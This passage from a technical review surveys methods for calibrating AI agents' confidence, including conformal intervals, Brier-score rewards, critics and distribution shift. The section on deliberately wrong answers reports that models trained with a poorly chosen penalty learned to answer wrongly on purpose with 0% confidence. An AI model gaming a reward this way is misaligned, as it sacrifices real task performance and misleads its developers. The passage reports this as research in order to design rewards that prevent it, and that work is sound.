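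A high safety score didn't prove that the agent was using the predictions well, since an agent that gets little done has few chances to break rules. When the researchers inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7 out of 100.

The guardrails labelled each action as risky or not and listed the rules it might break. They gave no probabilities, so the study shows how often the warnings were wrong, but not whether a model could have identified which ones were likely to be wrong.

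### Learning from failed predictions

An agent can at least discover some mistakes afterwards if it records what it expected. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that predicts the result of an action, acts, and compares the prediction with what happened. When the two differ, it proposes a rule, such as "heating this compound above 80 °C destroys it". The agent does not rely on the rule until later evidence from enough separate episodes and independent tests supports it. A rule that applies to more than one object also needs evidence from different objects. If the rule later fails, the agent narrows or drops it.

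With learned rules, the agent completed 66.4% of ALFWorld tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 42.5% without them. Using GPT-5.4, it completed 76.1% with the rules and 44.8% without. The rules also let the agent plan several steps ahead, so the improvement does not come only from recognizing bad predictions.

EvoBelief's test comes closer to measuring reliability than anything in the lookahead experiments, because it uses outcomes that the model did not generate. But it only determines whether each rule can influence decisions, not how far off a prediction could be. It also works only when a mistake has a visible result, which a wrong value judgment usually does not.

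### Judging how good a result would be

In the Diplomacy and household experiments, a rule gave the value of every result as the number of supply centres or the number of steps left. An agent that deletes files or plans research has no such rule and has to judge the value itself.

The earlier example of deleting old files shows how much this can add to the error. The agent expected a benefit of 10 if nobody needed the files and a loss of 100 if somebody did, and it put the chance of the loss at p = 5%. The two results differ in value by D = 110, so its estimate was 10 − 0.05 × 110 = 4.5. Let a be the standard deviation of the error in p and b that of the error in D. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the error variance of the estimate is

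s² = D²a² + p²b² + a²b².

Suppose a is 2 percentage points and b is 100. If the agent counts only the error in its prediction, s is 110 × 0.02 = 2.2, about half its estimate of 4.5. If it also counts the error in its valuation, s is 5.8, larger than the estimate. The agent would appear to have a safety margin almost entirely because it treated its own valuation as exact.

Researchers can measure a only by comparing predictions with outcomes. To measure b, they need something to compare the valuations with, which for hard judgments is usually expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals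 in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Most others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. Other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably, but Fable's result is clearly below the human figure.

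A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models could not search the web. Fable's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, but none of the other models tested at different effort levels improved consistently.

#### A different standard, applied consistently

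Part of the models' error was systematic. Each proposal answered a question, and the models focused on how well it answered that question, although the judges' instructions were not to. Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is far worse than guessing.

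A score that low suggests that the models consistently preferred the wrong feature, which the sampling spread would not show. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

Another systematic error is to approve of nearly everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' judgments of whether research proposals are sound with those of experts. The older model Llama-3.3-70B accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. Its judgments contained some information about quality, but its leniency depended largely on how the request was worded.

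#### Confidence in a value judgment

The models in *TASTE* stated a probability that each proposal would win. Baig and colleagues turned these probabilities into choices and scored only the choices, so the published accuracies do not show whether the models were more confident when they were right.

When the researchers swapped the order of two proposals, the models' probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. The order has nothing to do with quality, so if a model gives 70% in one order and 45% in the other, at least one answer must be off by 12.5 points or more. Models whose probabilities moved further also tended to be less accurate. An agent could run this check without an answer key, but the check would miss any bias that doesn't depend on the order.

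Before discussion, the researchers' own confidence in their preferences only weakly predicted whether other researchers shared them. Strongly confident preferences matched 59% of the time, compared with 53% for all preferences. After discussion, the figures were 68% and 49%.

The discussions also showed why people disagreed. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. More evidence could settle disagreements about expectations, and rereading the proposal could settle those caused by misreading. But two researchers who expect the same results can still disagree about which proposal is better because they weigh its qualities differently. When a model disagrees with them in such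 a case, the size of its error depends on whose standard it should be using.

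## Can training or recalibration make an agent's confidence reliable?

Most of the evidence so far concerns agents with no training in judging their own reliability. With a record of past outcomes, a developer can correct an agent's confidence from outside or train the agent to state it more accurately. Such a record can reveal errors that repeated answers and panels of models miss, because comparing answers with the truth can expose a mistake even when every answer repeats it.

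### Rescaling the stated confidence

The simplest correction replaces each stated probability with another one. It works on the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to their software agents, uses the formula

ln(new odds) = a × ln(stated odds) + b.

The developer chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of cases kept out of training. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, and its temperature T is 1/a. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) tested several corrections on networks that had become more accurate but worse calibrated, and found that temperature scaling, though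 very simple, was often the most effective.

Temperature scaling cannot move a probability from above 50% to below it, which matters for agents that usually fail. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, it could at best have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 99% to just over 50%. Platt scaling could have lowered it to the actual success rate of 22% because it also has the shift b.

Neither method improves discrimination, because a formula that always turns a higher input into a higher output keeps the cases in the same order. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, applied temperature scaling to an agent's token probabilities on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The calibration error fell from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC stayed at 0.61. The one exception is an agent that tends to be more confident when it is about to fail, as Llama was on household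 chores. Platt scaling's fitted *a* can then be negative, which reverses the order and would turn Llama's AUROC of 0.29 into 0.71.

The same limit applies to an agent's estimate of its error s. Suppose the agent states errors of 0.7 for action A and 2.1 for action B, when the true errors are 2 and 6. Multiplying both estimates by about 2.9 corrects them. If the agent instead states 2 for both, any rescaling will still give both actions the same error.

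### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Split conformal prediction turns a record of errors into an interval around each new estimate. It does not assume that the errors follow a normal distribution or that the agent's estimates are any good. Suppose a developer wants intervals that contain the true value 80% of the time:

1. The developer takes nine earlier actions that played no part in the agent's training and whose true values are now known. The agent's estimates were off by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 9, ignoring direction.
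2. With n past cases, the developer takes the error in position (n + 1) × 0.8, counting from the smallest and rounding the position up. Here that is the eighth error, which is 6.
3. The agent rates a new action at 12, so its interval runs from 6 to 18.

The proof relies on ranking the new error together with the nine old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places, and in eight of them it is no larger than 6. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves in general that the interval contains the true value with at least the chosen probability.

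The developer needs at least 19 cases for a 95% interval and 99 cases for a 99% interval. With only nine cases, a 95% interval would require the error in tenth place, which does not exist. Coverage also varies more when the record is small. The 80% coverage is an average over all the sets of nine cases that the developer might have collected, and the coverage from any one set has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, this falls to about 1 point.

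The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as the new case having "no special status" among the old ones. An agent's highest-rated action fails this requirement if the old cases are ordinary actions, because the agent chose it for its high rating. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the agent's errors are independent and normally distributed. An interval that covers 90% of ordinary actions then covers the highest-rated one only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The developer can restore the guarantee by using only the errors of past highest-rated actions, provided the agent chose them in the same way from similar sets of options. The resulting interval is reliable for the highest-rated action but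 gives no information about the errors of the other options.

The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every kind of case without further assumptions. Suppose half of an agent's actions resemble A, with an error of 2, and half resemble B, with an error of 6. A 90% conformal interval then extends about 7.7 on either side of the estimate for both kinds. It contains nearly all the true values for actions like A but only 80% of those for actions like B. The developer can make the intervals vary by dividing each past error by the agent's own estimate of s before ranking them, then multiplying the resulting cutoff by the estimate of s for the new case, but the widths then distinguish between cases only as well as the agent's estimates of s do.

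### Using the record of the whole run

A correction can improve discrimination only if it uses information that the stated confidence doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues look for this information in the token probabilities from an agent's whole run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, computes 48 numbers from each run. Some describe how the probabilities change from step to step or vary within a step, and others describe the first and last steps or the length of the run. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the run succeeded. The better of the method's two versions sets many of the weights to zero.

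They tested it on eight benchmarks. The results below are for SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very difficult expert questions). Each cell gives the ECE followed by the AUROC.

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.66 | 0.454 / 0.59 | 0.656 / 0.61 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 / 0.70 | 0.424 / 0.61 | 0.686 / 0.60 |
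| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071 / 0.70 | 0.139 / 0.61 | 0.436 / 0.63 |
| Whole run | 0.068 / 0.75 | 0.102 / 0.71 | 0.031 / 0.64 |

The whole run added useful information on the first two benchmarks. The fall in calibration error on HLE is less impressive than it looks, because AUROC hardly improved. The method's Brier score there was 0.09, which an agent with a 10% success rate could match by stating 10% every time. Temperature scaling probably did badly on HLE because it could not bring high probabilities below 50%.

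The method is practical with little data. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 labelled runs, it had a lower average error than neural networks that read the full sequence of probabilities, and its results varied much less. But the most predictive single feature usually described the first or last step, so some of the information is available only after the run ends. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled which runs had succeeded, so the calibrator learned to predict that model's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Those verdicts agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time.

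### Rewarding an honest probability

A developer can also train the agent to state better probabilities. This requires a reward that is highest when the agent reports its true chance of success, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one. If the true chance is p and the agent states c, its expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The agent's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

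Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. Training with this penalty would teach the agent to claim certainty whenever success was more likely than failure.

#### Deliberately wrong answers

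If training rewards only the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, the agent can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four sets of questions.

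*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

If the penalty counts double, a model can score better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An honest model's expected reward is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. With a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to exploit this, though not on every dataset. The table shows the same Qwen model's accuracy on questions about a set of documents, some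 of which the researchers had removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct answers minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correct answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, where honest attempts earned the least reward. Some answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another.

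#### Results on single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a similar set, HotpotQA. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analyzed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE 0.03 and AUROC 0.69. On mathematics, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

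Unlike rescaling, this training improved discrimination, so the model must have learned to use information that its confidence had not previously reflected. The written analysis contributed less than the reward. Without the analysis, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, while adding an analysis to the ordinary model only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training a model to assess its own answers was not always better than using a separate model to assess them. Damani and colleagues also trained a second network of the same size to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Its AUROC was slightly lower than the self-assessing model's on HotpotQA, at 0.66, but higher on mathematics, at 0.78. The self-assessing model matched that mathematics score only after the researchers showed it examples of good uncertainty analyses. These examples also improved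 its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but lowered its accuracy on those questions from 51% to 44%.

Later work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, also uses the confidence a model expresses within its reasoning. But all these methods score one answer against a known correct answer, whereas an agent usually learns whether it succeeded only at the end of a long task.

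### Scoring every step against the final outcome

Hathidara extended the idea to whole tasks. After each action, the agent stated the probability that the attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, the training program gave each estimate a Brier reward based on the result. Judging individual actions would have been harder, because many actions can be reasonable at the same point in a task.

#### Training on recorded attempts

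The first experiments used recordings of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent doing household chores in ALFWorld, playing text adventures in TextWorld and shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent learned from about 1,000 recorded steps in each environment. The last column of the table shows how well its trained confidence predicted success after removing the effects of step number and output length.

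| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | After training, step number and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Before training, the same adjustment left the agent's confidence close to chance in all three environments. Training therefore taught the agent more than that long attempts tend to fail. Steps in the agent's most confident tenth were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt.

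Part of the improvement came from the agent learning to state a confidence at all. The untrained agent often left it out, and the evaluation counted a missing value as 50%. On the ALFWorld steps where the untrained agent did state a confidence, its AUROC was 0.61. The WebShop result is imprecise because it includes only about 20 steps from successful attempts.

In ALFWorld, the untrained agent's token probabilities predicted success better (AUROC 0.74) than the trained agent's stated confidence did (0.68). Training made the token probabilities less informative because the agent assigned higher probabilities to its words whether or not it was going to succeed. A developer who trains an agent's stated confidence may therefore lose token probabilities as a useful signal.

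Six versions of the reward, including the Brier score and the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, gave similar AUROCs on WebShop, between 0.82 and 0.88. These results do not show that improper rewards are safe, because AUROC would not detect an agent that exaggerated every probability while keeping them in the right order.

#### Training on live attempts

Hathidara then trained the agent in ALFWorld. In each of 120 rounds, it attempted four tasks six times each, and training rewarded both success and accurate confidence. Four versions of the confidence reward reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The success rate stayed at about 20%, so the agent did not learn to fail on purpose.

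Hathidara points out that most of this fall in ECE came from learning how rare success was. Failed attempts last much longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to attempts that succeeded. An agent that stated 5.7% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, at best slightly better than this constant guess.

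AUROC is more informative here, but only if the evaluation controls for step number and task difficulty. Over the trained agents' complete attempts, step number alone had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the agents' stated confidence. Hathidara therefore focused on the first three steps, where step number has no predictive value, and compared attempts at the same task to remove differences in difficulty.

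| AUROC in the first three steps | Untrained | Trained (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Step number alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence, all attempts compared | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average confidence for each task | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Confidence, attempts at the same task compared | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Training made the agent's confidence better at distinguishing successes from failures across all attempts, but not among attempts at the same task. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, the AUROC over all attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the AUROC within tasks stayed at chance. The agent had learned to recognize from the start which tasks it would probably fail, but not which of its attempts at a task were going badly. The within-task result is less certain, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after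 training.

The training method partly explains the result. When all six attempts at a task fail, the agent can learn only that the task is hard. To learn what a failing attempt looks like, it needs both successes and failures at the same task. In TextWorld, the agent's confidence became better at distinguishing successes from failures at the same task during the first three training steps, but only from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Hathidara could not tell whether the confidence reward caused the improvement.

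The trained confidence could help an agent decide whether to accept a task, but it would help little in choosing between two ways of doing the task, because training did not clearly improve the comparison this choice requires.

### Training a critic to predict the size of an error

A chance of success does not show how far off a number, such as a value of 12, might be. *From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to estimating s. In the common form of reinforcement learning it uses, an actor network produces answers and a critic network predicts the reward each answer will receive. Developers normally use the critic only during training, but Dhaliwal and colleagues keep it afterwards to estimate error.

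The actor estimated either the grams of carbohydrate in a described meal or the price of a household appliance. In one version, the reward was the negative of the absolute error, so an answer that was off by 8 grams earned −8. To predict this reward, the critic had to learn how large the actor's error was likely to be. If errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, s is about 1.25 times the expected absolute error, so a predicted error of 4 implies an s of about 5.

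They evaluated the critic by removing the answers with the largest predicted errors first and tracking the average error of the rest. They then measured the area between this curve and the curve for a perfect ordering, so a lower figure is better and zero is perfect. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Source of the error estimate | Meals | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 4.56 | 7.55 |
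| Confidence stated afterwards | 5.17 | 8.41 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 5.04 | 9.67 |
| Critic | 2.59 | 2.86 |

The critic was clearly the best at identifying large errors. It was nearly as good when the reward depended only on whether an answer was within a fixed distance of the truth (2.93 and 2.94). It runs once, on the finished answer, adding only 2.4% to the running time. However, ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples produced more accurate answers. Its average error on meals was 9.5 grams, compared with 11.4 for this method.

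The evaluation measures discrimination but not calibration. A critic that predicted half of every error would get the same score as one that predicted the full error. Shrinkage needs predictions of the right size as well as the right order, so a developer could keep the critic's ranking and rescale its predictions by comparing them with actual errors on separate cases.

Using such a critic for an agent's actions is also difficult because their outcomes depend partly on chance. For the earlier bet on a fair coin, a critic trained on payouts would learn to predict an error of 10, even though s is zero. This problem doesn't arise for meals and appliances, because each has one recorded value.

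### When outcomes are rare, late or impossible to repeat

All these methods need outcomes that somebody can check, and training usually needs thousands of them. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions for HotpotQA, and Dhaliwal and colleagues used about 16,000 products and 27,000 meals. Hathidara's live training took 2,880 attempts, but even that many would not be enough if success were very rare. In live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of its attempts. Only two or three test tasks had both successes and failures, which was too few to tell whether the agent's confidence distinguished between them.

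Serious harm is often rarer still. Suppose deleting a certain kind of folder is worth 5 when nothing goes wrong and −10,000 in the one case in 1,000 where it destroys something vital. The expected value of a deletion is then about −5. A record of 500 deletions has a 61% chance of containing no disasters, in which case the agent's estimate of 5 will look accurate. It would take about 3,000 deletions without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. A conformal interval does not solve this, because a 99% interval can leave out the disaster and still achieve its stated coverage.

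Delay also makes a record less useful. If an action's consequences take a year to appear, the developer may have replaced the model by then, and the new model may make different errors.

Hathidara's method relies on repeated attempts, which an agent cannot make when an action is irreversible. A sensible agent also avoids actions that look disastrous, so it never learns how accurate its estimates of them were. A developer can let the agent practise in a simulation, but it then learns how often it is wrong about the simulation rather than about the real world.

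For value judgments, someone must also decide how good each outcome was. If a person or another model provides these scores, the agent learns to predict how far its judgments will differ from that judge's. When the agent and the judge overlook the same harm, the agent's estimate counts as correct, and training makes the agent more confident in it.

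## Do uncertainty estimates hold up in unfamiliar situations?

A record of past outcomes can correct an agent's confidence only while new cases resemble the recorded ones. Researchers call a departure from this resemblance a distribution shift, and under one, the guarantee behind conformal intervals, for example, no longer holds. An agent can encounter such a shift in three ways.

Its setting can change, as when an agent that has cleared folders on one company's servers moves to a hospital's records system.

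An agent may consider an action that appears nowhere in its records, such as merging two patient databases that follow different rules. It then has no past errors on similar actions to learn from, even if it knows the setting well.

The agent's own search can also cause the shift, even when nothing in the outside world has changed. If the agent drafts a hundred plans and picks the one with the highest rating, the plans it carries out are not typical of the plans it drafts.

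### Unfamiliar compared with what?

A picture of a letter is plainly off-distribution for a small network trained on handwritten digits. It is much harder to say what is off-distribution for a language model. Companies train these models on a large part of the public internet, along with other text and many practice tasks, and mostly do not publish the data, so an outsider can't look up whether a model has seen something like the case at hand.

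Even a complete list of the training data would not settle whether a case is familiar, because a case can resemble the data in one respect and differ in another. The hospital may run a common database program that the training data covers in thousands of pages, but name its folders by a local rule that no public text mentions. If the agent is deciding which folder to delete, the naming rule matters more than the program.

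Most current tests call a case "out of distribution" if it differs from those used to train or check the model's confidence. This is easier to determine than whether the case is entirely new to the model. For example, a model whose confidence training covered only mathematics may be tested on trivia questions whose answers it read during pretraining. Such tests show whether confidence estimates carry over to another subject, but they may understate how unreliable those estimates are in entirely new cases.

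### An early test on image classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared common uncertainty methods as the test data became less like the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They also trained networks to predict whether people would click on an advertisement, then replaced a growing share of the input data with random values. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the shifted versions of each dataset. The "upper quartile" is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

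| Method | Photos, median | Photos, upper quartile | Adverts, median | Adverts, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the shift grew, for every method tested. Temperature scaling helped on the photographs, though less than an ensemble did under strong distortion. On the adverts, it was worse than no correction. It applies a single constant fitted to familiar cases, so it cannot adjust when the cases change. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Methods that put the uncertainty only in a network's last layer did worse than an ordinary network on distorted photographs. Reward models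 that share a frozen network and differ only in their output heads may have the same problem.

Ovadia and colleagues also tried inputs for which no available answer was right. Most methods gave high confidence when a network trained on digits received images from an unrelated collection. In another test, networks that had learned to recognize ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA received a mix of those and 60 kinds they had never seen. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. Results were better for text classifiers, where most methods gave their lowest confidence to sentences from an unrelated source.

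### Confidence learned on mathematics

Recent experiments ask the same question of language models. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models to state their confidence twice. The first statement comes before the model reasons, and training rewards it for matching the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. The second comes after the answer, and training rewards it for matching whether that particular answer is right. The training questions were all mathematics problems. These are the results for the second statement:

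| Questions | 7B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 30B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 0.028 | 0.81 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 38% | 0.093 | 0.59 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63% | 0.082 | 0.81 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.296 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.67 |

The larger model's calibration was almost unchanged on science questions, but both models were badly overconfident on SimpleQA. If the smaller model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence there was about 35%, although only 5% of its answers were right. Compared with mathematics, its accuracy had fallen by 73 points but its confidence by only about 43. The training still helped, since the smaller model's expected calibration error on SimpleQA had been even higher before training, at 0.720.

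Calibration could weaken without discrimination weakening, and vice versa. On trivia, both models separated right from wrong answers at least as well as on mathematics, so a developer with some trivia results could have fixed the calibration by rescaling the models' confidence. On science questions, the smaller model had a tolerable ECE, but its AUROC was not far above chance. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have received by stating 38% confidence in every answer.

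Good calibration on familiar questions did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the targets of the two statements swapped. For the smaller model, this version was slightly better calibrated than the original on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028), so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have chosen it, but it was much worse calibrated on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296).

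#### A probe that turned pessimistic

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before answering. Their method, CoCA, rewards the confidence statement and the answer separately. The training again used only mathematics, but the tests also covered programming and factual questions. For comparison, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict success from the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the ECE in each subject.

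| Source of confidence | Mathematics | Programming | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA, 1.5B model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CoCA, 3B model | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| CoCA, 7B model | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Probe, 7B model | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Stated confidence without confidence training, 7B model | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

CoCA's confidence carried over fully for the smallest model. The 3B model lost most on programming, and the 7B model lost most on facts. A developer therefore can't assume that the loss measured on one model or subject applies to another.

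The probe did nearly as well as CoCA on mathematics but failed on programming, where even a model without confidence training was much better calibrated. The model solved 77% of the programming problems, but the probe's ECE of 0.71 means that its average estimate was only about 6%. Its AUROC was 0.62, so it still ranked the problems somewhat better than chance. An agent that relied on these estimates would have turned down work it could usually do.

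Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the whole response for both accuracy and calibration. The resulting model was better calibrated on mathematics (0.09 versus 0.12 in that comparison) but worse on programming (0.23 versus 0.15), where its AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52.

### When a correction does more harm than good

The probe is not the only learned correction that lost to raw numbers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, correct a model's confidence without an answer key:

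1. The model answers each practice question twice, and a program records only whether the two answers agree.
2. One agreement says little about one question, so the program pools questions on which the model's token probabilities were similar and finds how often the answers agreed.
3. It fits a rising step function from token probability to agreement rate.
4. For a new question, the model answers once, and the function turns its token probability into a confidence.

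A second version first trains a score to predict agreement from the model's internal activity, then applies the same step function to that score. Both versions target agreement among repeated answers rather than correctness, so, like comparing the answers directly, they miss errors that the answers share.

The table compares their ECE when the practice questions came from the same dataset as the test questions and when they did not. The method in the last column needs no practice questions because it samples 100 more answers to each test question and counts how many agree with the first.

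| Test | Raw token probability | Corrected token probability | Learned score, corrected | Agreement of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics, other dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Mathematics, other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Factual questions, same dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| Factual questions, other dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

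The correction more than halved the error when used within one mathematics dataset, but raised the error by almost 40% when it was derived from a different one. Both datasets contain fairly easy mathematics problems, so the difference between them seems small. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement varies between datasets. On factual questions, the correction still helped after a change of dataset, but much less than it did within a single dataset.

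The learned score held up better under the changes. The changes did not affect the agreement among 100 answers, because this method measures the model's behaviour on the new question and does not depend on an old relationship still holding. But it requires generating 100 answers instead of one, and its error on factual questions was substantial with or without a shift.

### Agents in new environments

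All these tests concern single answers, and there is much less evidence about agents. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator uses token probabilities from an agent's whole run. They also fitted one version to several benchmarks together and applied it to GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools, where it had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. This is encouraging, but low calibration error alone does not show that the calibrator could identify the runs that fail.

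Hathidara tested confidence training in both ALFWorld and TextWorld, but trained an agent again for the second environment. The training method therefore works in both, though the result doesn't show whether confidence learned in ALFWorld would be informative in TextWorld. Some of what an agent learns about its own reliability probably won't transfer. For instance, the number of steps was among the best predictors of failure in household chores, but the number that indicates likely failure depends on how long tasks normally take. An agent that tends to become overconfident late in long tasks would lose this useful correction when it enters an unfamiliar environment.

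Lin and colleagues add that an agent's tools and environment contribute uncertainty that cannot be estimated by inspecting the model itself.

### A search that finds underestimated errors

When an agent searches for the best action, even a few bad error estimates can determine which one it picks. In an illustration with made-up numbers, an agent compares a hundred actions, all truly worth 5. Its prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6. The agent knows the error's standard deviation for ninety of the actions, but believes it is only 2 for the other ten, perhaps because they look like routine work.

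| | Ten actions, error underestimated | Ninety actions, error known |
|---|---|---|
| Error the agent assumes | 2 | 6 |
| Weight on the rating | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Highest rating, on average | 14.2 | 19.8 |
| Highest adjusted rating, on average | 11.4 | 8.0 |

The ten make up only a tenth of the options, but the agent picks one of them about 93% of the time. It expects a value of around 11 and gets 5. Searching for high adjusted ratings favours actions whose value the agent has overestimated and whose error it has underestimated, which adds a second optimizer's curse to the first.

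An ordinary check would not reveal the problem. The agent assumes an average error variance of 32.8, and the true average is 36, so its typical error estimate is only about 5% too low. The problem gets worse when the agent considers more actions. If it misjudges a hundred actions out of a thousand, the highest adjusted rating averages about 15.4 among the misjudged actions and 8.9 among the rest.

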